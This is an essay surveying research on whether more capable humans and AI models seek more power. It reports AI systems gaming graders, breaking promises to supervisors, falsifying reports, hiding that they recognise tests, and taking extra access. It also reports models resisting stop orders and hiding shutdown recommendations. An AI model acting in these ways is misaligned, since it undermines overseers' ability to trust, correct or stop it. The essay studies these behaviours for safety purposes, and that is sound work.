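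Most people also find that they lose less by trading than by fighting. An AI that wanted paperclips could likewise sell its work and use the money to buy paperclips, which would avoid the losses and danger of a war. That reasoning depends on people and other machines being strong enough to inflict serious losses on the AI.

### Does less crime mean better goals?

More intelligent people are less likely to have criminal convictions. Some people take this as evidence against the orthogonality thesis, reasoning that if intelligence and good behaviour go together, a superintelligent machine might be well behaved too.

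As Bostrom states it, the thesis is only about what is possible, so the correlation can't refute it. But many people who worry about AI rely on the stronger claim that we can't count on intelligence to bring humane goals. A close link between intelligence and decency in humans would be some evidence against that claim.

Convictions are a poor measure of decency, however. If intelligent offenders are half as likely to get caught, they will have half as many convictions even if they commit just as many crimes. Intelligent people also tend to have better alternatives to crime. An accountant with a good salary has less need to steal than someone who can't find work, and more to lose. In the inequality above, *B* is higher for the accountant, so two people with identical goals could behave differently.

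To find out whether goals differ with intelligence, researchers would need to compare people with similar incomes and prospects, preferably in situations where they could break rules without being caught. The personality data suggest that any difference is small, since intelligence is almost unrelated to psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

Even if intelligence did make people kinder, the trend might not continue in machines. Large rockets may explode less often than small ones because their builders test them more carefully, but a rocket a hundred times larger would not necessarily be safer still. We would need to know why intelligent people were kinder, and whether the same cause operated in an AI.

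### How did humans come to dominate other species?

Few people want to dominate orangutans. Yet companies have cleared large areas of their forest to produce palm oil, and most people who buy the soap and biscuits made from it never think about the animals. Humans as a group have enormous power over other species, and they use it mainly to get other things they want.

Humans' effect on orangutans is the best human example for defenders of instrumental convergence. The gap in ability is much larger than any between people, and the case shows that a weaker party can lose nearly everything even if the stronger one has no wish to rule it. LeCun is right that orangutans are intelligent but not domineering, but their temperament has not protected them from us.

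The comparison is less useful for understanding what intelligence does for an individual. Grace contrasts Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the world. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that millions of people built up and shared, and from the institutions that let them work together. Even with von Neumann's help, the bomb project took many thousands of people several years.

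Grace also notes that more intelligent species don't always control less intelligent ones, as with elephants and gnats. So an AI slightly cleverer than any human might achieve little alone, especially if people denied it money, legal rights and trust.

But AI systems may be well placed to gain the advantages that made humans powerful as a group. They can already read much of what people have written, and Grace's best guess is that they will coordinate more easily than people do. Patel makes a similar point about Britain. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor. But a country with many inventors like him could build an empire, even though most of them presumably had no plans to rule anyone.

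Corporations are an intermediate case. They can do things no individual could, and they seek profit and influence, yet Grace points out that people generally regard them as a manageable problem. But Russell argued in the 2019 debate that fossil-fuel companies had foreseen global warming decades ago and outmanoeuvred the rest of humanity to keep selling their products. Both descriptions could be accurate, because companies still depend on human employees, customers and courts. A group of AI systems might eventually depend on them much less.

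## Why might a trained AI differ from a gifted person?

Gifted people have much the same social drives as everyone else. They each have one body and one working life, and they live among people who could stop them. A trained AI may share none of this. Most of these differences make the human record too reassuring as a guide to AI, but a few make it too alarming. The record also provides almost no evidence about intelligent minds that lack ordinary social motives.

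### A motive that nearly everyone shares

In December 2025 Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, proposed an explanation for why more clever people don't pursue power ruthlessly, even though it is useful for so many purposes. He thinks most people are held back by a drive he calls Approval Reward. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner, a system that does more of whatever has earned it a reward. In his account, other people's approval is a reward, just as food is for a hungry person. His later *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes how this drive grows into a wish for friends and idols to like us, admire us and give us credit.

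The drive also works when nobody is watching. Someone who has often enjoyed praise for honesty starts to feel some of the same pleasure from imagining the praise, and ends up proud of being honest even when nobody will know. People judge their own desires in this way too, which is why a smoker can crave a cigarette and be ashamed of the craving. Byrnes thinks the drive even sustains most long-term plans. An 18-year-old student has never had the rewards of being a doctor, but she can already enjoy being someone who is working to become one.

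Approval Reward leads people to respect what others want as well as how they feel. Sympathy alone would not have this effect. An AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and drug them.

Byrnes predicts that an AI without the drive would be ruthless, by which he means that it would care about outcomes in the world and judge everything else, including rules and people, by its effect on those outcomes. If it wanted to cure cancer, it would also want to keep that goal until it had succeeded. He doubts that simply rewarding good behaviour would help. He thinks a robot rewarded each time its owner noticed it following a rule would learn to want the owner to notice, and would break the rule whenever the owner wasn't looking.

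If Byrnes is right, studies of gifted people could not have detected the effects of Approval Reward, because almost everyone in them had it. This is an extreme case of range restriction, since a motive that doesn't vary can't correlate with anything. Byrnes estimates that roughly 1 percent of people lack an inner wish to follow norms. SMPY's 334 profoundly gifted respondents would then include about three such people, who have not been identified. We therefore can't learn from the human record how a very intelligent mind without Approval Reward would behave.

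In another respect the record may be too alarming, because some of what ambitious people do comes from vanity or spite, and an AI need not have either. Approval Reward also makes people seek credit and status, so an AI without it would lack a common human reason for ambition and would want a title only if it were useful. Byrnes thinks designers should also leave out the human drives to pick fights and to enjoy an enemy's suffering.

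#### Is the drive real, and would AI lack it?

Today's language models are a counterexample to the prediction of ruthlessness, because they are usually helpful and considerate. Byrnes accepts this and says it is because they were trained to imitate people who have Approval Reward. He expects them to be overtaken by a different kind of AI that learns mainly from rewards. Such an AI would have nothing like Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. His expectation looks less likely to be right than it did in 2025, since language models have kept improving quickly. But a growing part of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, so his worry could still apply to them.

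Some of Byrnes's readers found the concept too broad. For example, he uses it to explain why people save for a car, when they might just be looking forward to having one. The complaint is fair, because if every patient or decent act counts as a search for approval, it is hard to say what evidence would refute the theory.

Other readers pointed out that people are often callous towards strangers and enemies, whose approval means little to them. An AI with a perfect copy of the human drive for approval might treat its developers kindly and most of humanity badly. Approval Reward may explain why gifted people behave well towards their colleagues, but it would not by itself make a powerful AI safe.

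### Could training link ability to ambition?

Intelligence and the desire for rank are only weakly correlated in people, apparently because they have largely separate causes. In an AI, a single training process can produce both. During reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that whatever led to high scores becomes more common. This can strengthen any motive that helps the model score well, along with its skill at the task.

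*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to track how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward, then in one round

change in a trait's average = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward,

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose that a model thinks about what the scorer wants in 20 percent of its attempts, and that these succeed 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the rest. The average reward is then 0.54 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.032. The share of such attempts rises by 0.032/0.54, or about 6 percentage points, to 26 percent.

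Training can strengthen a trait even if the trait doesn't make a model's answers better. If a model's best answers also happen to be its boldest, training will make it bolder, although nobody set out to reward boldness. *Trait Hitchhiking* calls such traits hitchhikers. Training could strengthen a taste for influence in the same way if that taste tended to accompany good answers.

#### Why varied training may favour general strategies

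Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, each with its own scoring. One such strategy is seeking reward itself.

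A separate essay, *Physics of RL*, reaches a similar conclusion using a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking competes with skills useful in only one environment. An even simpler version of the model shows how this competition works.

Suppose that reward-seeking (working out what the scorer rewards and producing it) succeeds 60 percent of the time in every environment. A local skill succeeds only 30 percent of the time at first, but gains 5 percentage points with each round of training in its own environment, up to 90 percent. Each round multiplies the odds that the model uses reward-seeking rather than the local skill by the ratio of their success rates. The first round in a new environment therefore doubles the odds (60/30 = 2). By the seventh round the two strategies do equally well, and after that the local skill does better.

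Reward-seeking starts at 1 percent of attempts, and developers can afford 60 rounds in total, which they divide equally among the environments.

| Environments | Rounds in each | Reward-seeking at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | almost 0% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 12 | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 99.7% |

Reward-seeking never improves in this example. Varied training favors it because the model keeps encountering tasks for which it has not yet developed a local skill. The change is abrupt, so developers who moved from four environments to five might not expect much to happen.

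The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. If only one attempt in a million were reward-seeking at first, six environments would raise that share to just 3 percent, but ten would make reward-seeking nearly universal. *Physics of RL* finds the same trade-off.

These results depend on reward-seeking having an early advantage. If it succeeded only 30 percent of the time, it would never increase in any environment. *Physics of RL* likewise assumes that reward-seeking does better on average at first and carries over to new tasks at least as well as local skills do. It describes some of its other assumptions as unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into just two kinds. Apollo Research reports that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking in real models, but vigji (2026) looked for this effect in an open model and did not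 find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

#### From reward to influence

The winning strategy need not be sinister. Reading the instructions carefully and doing arithmetic also work in nearly every environment, as a reader of *Physics of RL* remarked. Even a reward-seeking model might behave well if it considered what a good scorer would reward. The danger is greatest when a scorer is easy to fool, because a reward-seeking model then has a reason to cheat that a model trying to do the task lacks.

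Wanting high scores is also different from wanting power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as only one of several motives that training could favour. A model that cares about its score on the present task has little reason to want influence next year. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the possibility of a model that wants people to keep using it, which would have more reason to want influence over whoever makes that decision.

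The weak link between intelligence and ambition in people is too reassuring as a guide to AI, because the same set of training scores shapes both an AI's motives and its abilities, which isn't true of a person. The mathematics doesn't determine which motives training will link to ability, and they could include the wish to be helpful.

### Would a model inherit a human character?

Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing. It can continue a letter better if it represents what sort of person is writing. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based what they call the persona selection model on this idea. They argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to.

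*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* places the features that simulate these characters between the text a model reads and the lower-level features that determine its words. Rewarding a particular answer in training may therefore also strengthen the kind of character who would give that answer.

If this is right, traits come in bundles and developers can't easily adjust them one at a time. *Trait Hitchhiking* cites earlier research in which models that learned to cheat their scoring also became misaligned in other ways. Good traits may spread the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, and their scores improved on most of more than 50 benchmarks.

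The persona account makes human psychology more relevant to AI. If a model behaves like a brilliant, helpful person, then the finding that brilliant people are hardly more ambitious than others may apply to it too. Comparing AI to gifted people might even overstate the risk, since developers deliberately select a character that likes to help, while nobody selected Terman's children for modest aims.

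Language models learn from what people write, which doesn't give a balanced picture of gifted people's lives. Novels contain many more criminal masterminds than chemists who are content with their work. Psychologists found no consistent link between intelligence and manipulation, but a model could still learn the stereotype of the evil genius from fiction. Anthropic's researchers worry that models could learn a similar stereotype about AI, because HAL 9000 and the Terminator are among the best-known AI characters. If a model represents itself as a highly intelligent AI, its behavior might reflect those stories more than SMPY's surveys.

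Reinforcement learning could also change the character a model starts with. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses another simple model to illustrate "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training amplifies what is already common. A model that starts with a decent character may therefore keep it. In the worked example above, however, varied enough training made a strategy dominant even when it started at one in a million. People who expect models to stay human-like and people who expect them to become reward-seekers could agree about how both processes work, but they differ over how firmly early training fixes a character and how much reinforcement learning will follow.

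### Do safe motives have to be human ones?

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith asks whether it would be fatal if AI systems did end up with strange motives. He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think it would be.

As Carlsmith sets out their argument, current methods will produce AI systems with a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn high scores in training, and such a system would most want a world that humans would consider worthless. A superintelligent system could take over and create that world, so, on this argument, building one with current methods would lead to a worthless world.

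Carlsmith has some doubts about the first step. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but left them wanting other things. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn early on what people mean by honesty and helpfulness. That gives later training something to work with, since a model can hardly care about honesty without understanding it, though understanding it doesn't guarantee that the model will care.

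Carlsmith also thinks many pessimists treat evidence unevenly. They take a model's strange behaviour in a new situation as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't take good behaviour in a new situation as a sign that it is easier. Still, he finds some of the reasoning models have produced in experiments creepy, and thinks it quite plausible that their motives will turn out to be alien.

#### Goals and refusals

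Carlsmith's main reply is that an AI's motives don't have to be perfect unless people let it optimise the whole future. He accepts that a superintelligence pursuing even slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would produce a disaster. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if its goals are so good that people could safely let it optimise the whole future. Carlsmith doesn't want anyone to try to build one and would prefer AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive or overpower people.

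A refusal of this kind is a motive about actions, much like Thorstad's unwillingness to rob a bank. Carlsmith relies on a large *I* in the previous section's inequality for seizing power, where *I* is the agent's dislike of what it would have to do. Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on *T*, how much the agent would value the world it could make.

Carlsmith argues that these refusals can be strange in how they work, as long as they hold in every dangerous situation the AI actually meets. He compares them to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but are reliable enough for many practical uses.

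Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an obedient AI is a better aim for now than a perfect one, but they expect attempts to build one to fail, partly because an AI that also cares about results may look for ways to get around its scruples. An AI that refused to lie, for example, might mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Carlsmith admits that his reply doesn't solve this problem, or that of an AI that only pretends to have good motives during testing. Strange motives would also make it harder to predict which new situations will cause trouble.

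Carlsmith ends up more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on the refusals of AI systems that are smarter than humans and have alien drives. (He was about to start work at Anthropic when he wrote the essay, and he had discussed the issues at length with Soares.) They disagree partly about how much to infer from present models. So far, refusals have carried over to new situations, and Carlsmith expects this to continue at least up to the level of AI that could help with safety research. If much greater power changes which plans an AI considers, good behaviour at present is weaker evidence than he needs.

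Gifted people illustrate his point that an agent can be safe without perfect goals. Few have values that everyone else would want imposed on the world, yet other people live alongside them without much trouble. But their example is too reassuring, because none of them could have imposed their values by force.

### Copies, age and equals

An AI with the same motives as a gifted person would still be in a very different position, because it could copy itself. Many gifted people seem to avoid administration because it takes time from work they like better. An AI could have a copy do the administration while the original continued its research. Copies need computing power, which costs money, so an AI that wanted to get more done would have a stronger reason to seek resources than a person, who can't buy a copy of themselves. The lives of gifted people are therefore too reassuring as evidence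 about whether an AI would seek resources.

Copying also allows much harsher selection. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes how a training loop can run many instances of one model, carry forward those whose actions earn rewards, and drop the rest. Customers do something similar when they give the next job to the instance that completed the last one. When a company promotes one manager in ten, the other nine stay much as they were, but developers can make every later copy of an AI resemble the instance that was selected. The result depends on who or what judges the instances. People may reward an AI for stopping when it should, while an automated scorer that checks only whether the task is complete will always reward finishing it.

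Large numbers of copies make rare lapses more important too. Suppose that an agent with a chance to do something disastrous takes it once in 10,000 times. A human adviser who had 20 such chances in a career would have about a 0.2 percent risk of ever taking one. If 10,000 copies of an AI each had one chance, and their choices were independent, the risk that at least one would take it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

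Copies of the same model would probably tend to refuse together or fail together rather than choose independently, so lapses would be less frequent than this figure suggests but more serious. Redwood Research adds that an instance that picked up an ambitious goal might pass it on to others, for instance through a shared memory. But copies that each cared only about their own score would have no particular reason to help one another.

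#### How long does an agent have?

People tire and grow old, which limits what they can gain from power. Suppose that ten years spent building up influence would double what someone achieves in every later year, but that they achieve nothing else in the meantime. With *n* years left, seeking influence pays only if

2(*n* − 10) > *n*,

which means that *n* has to be more than 20. A scientist of 50 who expects to retire at 65 should stay in the laboratory. An AI that expected to run for a century should seek the influence, even if its goals were identical to hers.

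The human record therefore understates the ambition to expect from an AI that plans far ahead and expects to last. It may overstate the ambition to expect from many present systems, because a single run can end when the task does and developers often replace their models. An AI that cared only about its current task would have less time to benefit from influence than any gifted person has had. But an AI that cared about results after its replacement might have some reason to seek influence quickly.

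#### What if nobody could catch it?

Gifted people also live among near-equals. Even the most brilliant person in a country can't be sure of fooling everyone, and Byrnes asks in his *Notes* whether human decency depends on this. He went back and forth for a long time, and presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. An AI far more capable than people could make plans that nobody would ever catch, so imagining being caught would no longer deter it. It might even want admiration so badly that it brainwashed people into admiring it. In the pessimist's view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, who can shame one another.

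The optimist answers that people also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, who can't catch them falling short in the ordinary way, so pride in one's own virtues could survive a great imbalance of power. The optimist adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for about thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The pessimist thinks such pride still needs occasional contact with real people who might object, and notes that people often start behaving badly when they have unchecked power over others.

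One ruler is weak evidence for either side, and Lee's power was far from absolute. Studies of gifted people don't help settle the question, because even those in the top 1 in 10,000 were answerable to others, and an AI much more intelligent than any person might not be.

#### Whose help would it need?

As long as people run the data centres, an AI needs their cooperation, much as a politician needs other people's, so the human record is a reasonable guide on this point. If machines take over more of that work, the human record will become too reassuring.

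Byrnes argues that institutions depend on this cooperation more than on clever rules. Police officers, judges and tax officials could usually find ways to cheat if enough of them agreed to, but most don't because they take pride in doing the job properly and in exposing those who cheat. A gifted person with bad intentions has to get past thousands of such people. If AI systems without that pride filled most of these jobs, the same laws would offer much less protection, even if no single system were especially powerful. Keeping people in the most important posts would preserve some of that protection if they understood what the machines were doing and could stop them.

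## Do more capable AI models seek more power?

More capable AI models do not clearly seek more power in tests so far. Most models rarely take extra resources or privileges unless their instructions push them to, and the differences between models are only loosely related to capability. A related tendency grew during one OpenAI training run, in which later versions of the model increasingly did whatever they believed would earn a high score. It is hard to say how much of any such change comes from greater ability, because developers change a model's training at the same time.

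### What models say, and what they do in tests

Researchers can ask a model what it prefers, watch it in a staged test, or study its behaviour in real use, and the results may disagree. A model's statements about itself reflect the text it learned from and its later training, and may have little to do with how it acts when it controls a computer. Staged tests record actions, but their designers often search for situations that produce bad behaviour. Anthropic warns that when it finds failures this way, differences in failure rates between models may partly reflect which versions of a scenario the researchers happened to try. Behaviour in real use matters most, but serious attempts to gain power there may be too rare to measure.

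A model may also recognise a test and behave better because of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represented test prompts and ordinary prompts differently internally. It also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

A model may also identify a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests, compared with 12.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned the test unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

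Suppose both models would misbehave in 4 percent of real situations, but never in a test they recognised. If they recognised tests at those rates, researchers would find misbehaviour in 3.5 percent of tests for the older model and 2.2 percent for the newer one. The newer model would appear to misbehave over a third less often, even though the two behaved the same in real use. The distortion could be smaller, since a model that identifies a test when asked may not have noticed it during the test.

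#### Do larger models say they want power?

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that larger language models more often said they wanted power and resources. Later results are more mixed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much various models valued a set of possible outcomes, and scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. It then examined whether how closely a model's values matched the power scores was related to its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

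Most models had a moderate preference for power that required no force, and this preference did not change with capability. More capable models generally had a strong aversion to power gained by force, though there were exceptions. More capable models were also less willing to accept large changes to their own values. This is some evidence for instrumental convergence, since Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals as a useful means. But a model can object in a questionnaire to having its values changed and still do nothing to prevent it.

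### Do stronger models take more than they need?

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer. Each model did 400 ordinary tasks, such as setting up a secure login, that it could finish without taking extra access or resources. The researchers counted it as power-seeking if a model took more than the task required, for example by giving itself permanent access.

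An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags. The table gives the corrected rates and a separate score for resisting an order to abandon the work.

| Model | Power-seeking | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | .03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.3% | .03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | .34 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.8% | .30 |
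| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | .71 |

In all three families with two models, the lighter and cheaper model had the lower rate of power-seeking, which is some evidence that more capable models seek more power. But a rate of 0.8 percent is only about three tasks, and Azarm and colleagues think that some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's cases were hallucinations, in which it wrongly assumed that it should start the next job. Claude Opus 4.6 also completed the largest share of its tasks among the seven models, at least three-quarters, yet had a lower rate of power-seeking than GPT-5.2.

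More capable models may score higher partly because they work longer on hard tasks. Models sought power in 8.7 percent of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast usually stopped working on hard tasks after four or five turns, so it had fewer chances to seek power.

Some runs included a warning that the model would be terminated if it failed too many tasks. If the models cared much about survival, the warning should have increased power-seeking. The judge flagged 7 of 700 tasks with the warning alone and 14 of 700 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

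The resistance scores differ much more. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 percent of the security alerts that told it to stop work, because it took them for attempts at deception. The suspicion had some basis, since the researchers could deliver the alert only as an ordinary user's message. Stronger models may be better at noticing that an order looks odd, which would raise their resistance scores even if they had no wish to keep working.

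Researchers have also found little unprompted power-seeking in other tests. Hopman and colleagues built four realistic settings in which an agent could benefit from acquiring resources or protecting itself. According to a summary by Elstner, the only model that schemed under normal instructions was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did so 3 percent of the time in one setting. Adding text that urged the model to be independent and pursue its goals could produce high rates of scheming, but adding text from real products rarely did.

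*PropensityBench* (2025) puts models under more pressure. It gives them a safe tool that always fails and a forbidden one that works, then sends increasingly urgent messages. Across its 5,874 scenarios, capability and safety correlated at only about .10. But most of the scenarios are about weapons and hacking, while only 210 concern acquiring resources and 180 concern dominating other agents, so the overall correlation is weak evidence about power-seeking in particular.

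#### Does it matter whether the action would work?

A failure rate depends heavily on how researchers build the test, so *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied what made the rate change. The researchers put 23 models in 11 staged workplaces and collected 628,653 samples. In each workplace, a model could do something its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down.

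The researchers varied 12 features of the situation independently. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent working out how to reach a goal. These included whether the model's goal conflicted with people's goals, whether the model was threatened with replacement, and whether the forbidden action would succeed. The other six included the date and the wording of instructions.

Strategic features accounted for about half of the variation that all 12 features could explain. Järviniemi and colleagues then sorted the models into four groups by capability and found that the importance of strategic features didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. More capable models tended to respond more to a conflict of goals, especially Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. But the largest effect came from a workplace where those models often failed to send an email and asked the user for clarification,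 which may be a sensible response to a tense situation.

The action's chance of success made little difference to the models' behavior. This is some evidence against instrumental convergence in these models, since an agent that breaks rules as a means to an end should do so much more often when it is likely to work. But the models may have missed the cue, because the researchers described conflicts and threats at length and the chance of success more subtly.

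### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

When models come from different companies, any difference between them has many possible explanations. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead compared four versions of a single model, OpenAI's o3, taken from early to late in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

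When the grader, the automated program that scores a model's answers, rewards what users want, a model that tries to help users will behave like one that tries to get high scores. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues taught the models that what the grader rewarded differed from what users wanted.

Researchers generated thousands of false documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model on this set and another copy on a set with the preferences reversed. About 4,600 documents covered each party's preference. They described what the party liked but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

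The disagreement was essential because, in early trials, models taught only one party's preference tended to infer that other parties shared it. A model could then follow the grader's taste while sincerely trying to please users.

If *R*₁ is how often a model uses double quotation marks when it believes the grader likes them, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader dislikes them, the measure of siding with the grader is

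gap = ln[*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)] − ln[*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂)].

A gap of zero means the beliefs made no difference, and a positive gap means the model leaned towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three harmless choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. To do this, they retrained 36 copies of each version of o3 and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

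The average gap in the grader's favour across all tasks grew from the early version to the late one, whichever party was on the other side. Gaps between other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to anything they read. The increase in the grader's favour was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain in the other two.

#### A promise to a supervisor

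The researchers then used the same method to study honesty. Some copies of the model learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others learned the reverse. Each test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it, in about 300 attempts per condition.

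| Version of o3 | Believed grader rewarded finishing | Believed grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking a promise roughly doubled in the early version and increased almost 70-fold in the late one. A second test, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, gave a similar result.

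Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding problems. On one coding choice, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. So similar training can affect models very differently.

This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can change a model's aims as well as its abilities, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. The false documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, although the team checked several other explanations for the trend and found none adequate.

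#### Is pleasing a grader a way of seeking power?

Seeking high scores is different from seeking power, as the o3 results illustrate. The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it expected honesty to score well. If it expected taking extra computing power to lower its score, it would presumably take less.

The two motives could still be connected. A model might value approval for its own sake or seek it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Højmark and colleagues draw this distinction, but their method can't show which applies. Seeking approval to gain influence would be a case of instrumental convergence. Even a model that valued only approval might benefit from taking control of the grader, if it ever had a good chance of succeeding.

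### Does reinforcement learning increase instrumental goals?

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked more directly for goals such as avoiding shutdown. They gave the same 76 written scenarios to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). An AI judge then checked each answer for reasoning typical of self-preservation, deception or a similar strategy.

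The share of such answers was 25.0 percent before preference training and the reinforcement learning that followed it. It rose to 46.1 percent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 percent in the final version. Training would therefore appear to make models more inclined to seek power if the first version were compared with the peak, but less inclined if it were compared with the final version.

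The decline doesn't contradict the o3 result. OLMo's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to problems in areas like mathematics and coding, where a model can score well without hoarding resources. The two studies also measured different things, since the OLMo study recorded only what the model wrote and didn't let it take actions. The exact percentages are uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of answers on average, and on 55 percent at the peak.

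### Do errors become more systematic or more erratic?

A model that seeks power to reach a goal has to pursue that goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the mistakes of more capable models look more like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents.

They divided errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is erratic. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has the same average squared error as one that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. The error is all bias in the model that always says 110, and all variance in the model that alternates. In general,

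error = bias² + variance,

and Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, real programming problems and questions about AI safety, and the models generally attempted each at least 30 times. The longer models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors were. This held even across repeated attempts at the same question, so it wasn't only because hard questions take longer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to one question about disconnecting it, which is hard to reconcile with a stable goal of survival.

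Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions and somewhat more erratic on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards a target. Bias fell faster than variance as network size increased, which suggests that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

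Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, that share rises from 50 to 67 percent, even though the model has become less erratic.

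The tasks also had well-defined correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had not rewarded the wrong thing. They expect bias to dominate when training does reward the wrong thing. The late version of o3 is an example, since it broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done. Erratic errors on science questions are therefore weak evidence that a capable model would pursue high scores erratically.

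### Ability and training change together

In the human studies, the most able children often came from different homes, but nobody had tried to make them more modest than other children. Developers do try to control their models' motives, and they revise their methods with almost every release. If greater ability raised the rate of power-seeking by one percentage point per generation and better safety training lowered it by one, the measured rate would stay flat, and we would wrongly conclude that ability had no effect. If developers relied more on reinforcement learning with each generation, the rate might instead rise for reasons unrelated to ability.

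There are also far fewer models to study than people. The 628,653 samples that Järviniemi and colleagues collected describe the models' behaviour precisely, but the sample size for relating capability to behaviour is only 23, the number of models. With 23 models, a correlation would have to exceed about .41 to be statistically significant, and with the seven in *SysAdmin*, about .75. Terman's data made a correlation of .30 between intelligence and ambition unlikely, but the AI studies could easily miss one that large. Models from the same company also resemble one another, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

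System cards don't yet solve this problem. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports internal signs in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes that the model was attending to a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. They also cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. Both models are newer than those in the tests of power-seeking described above. But cheating on a task isn't the same as seeking power, and the two results come from different methods, so they can't show a trend.

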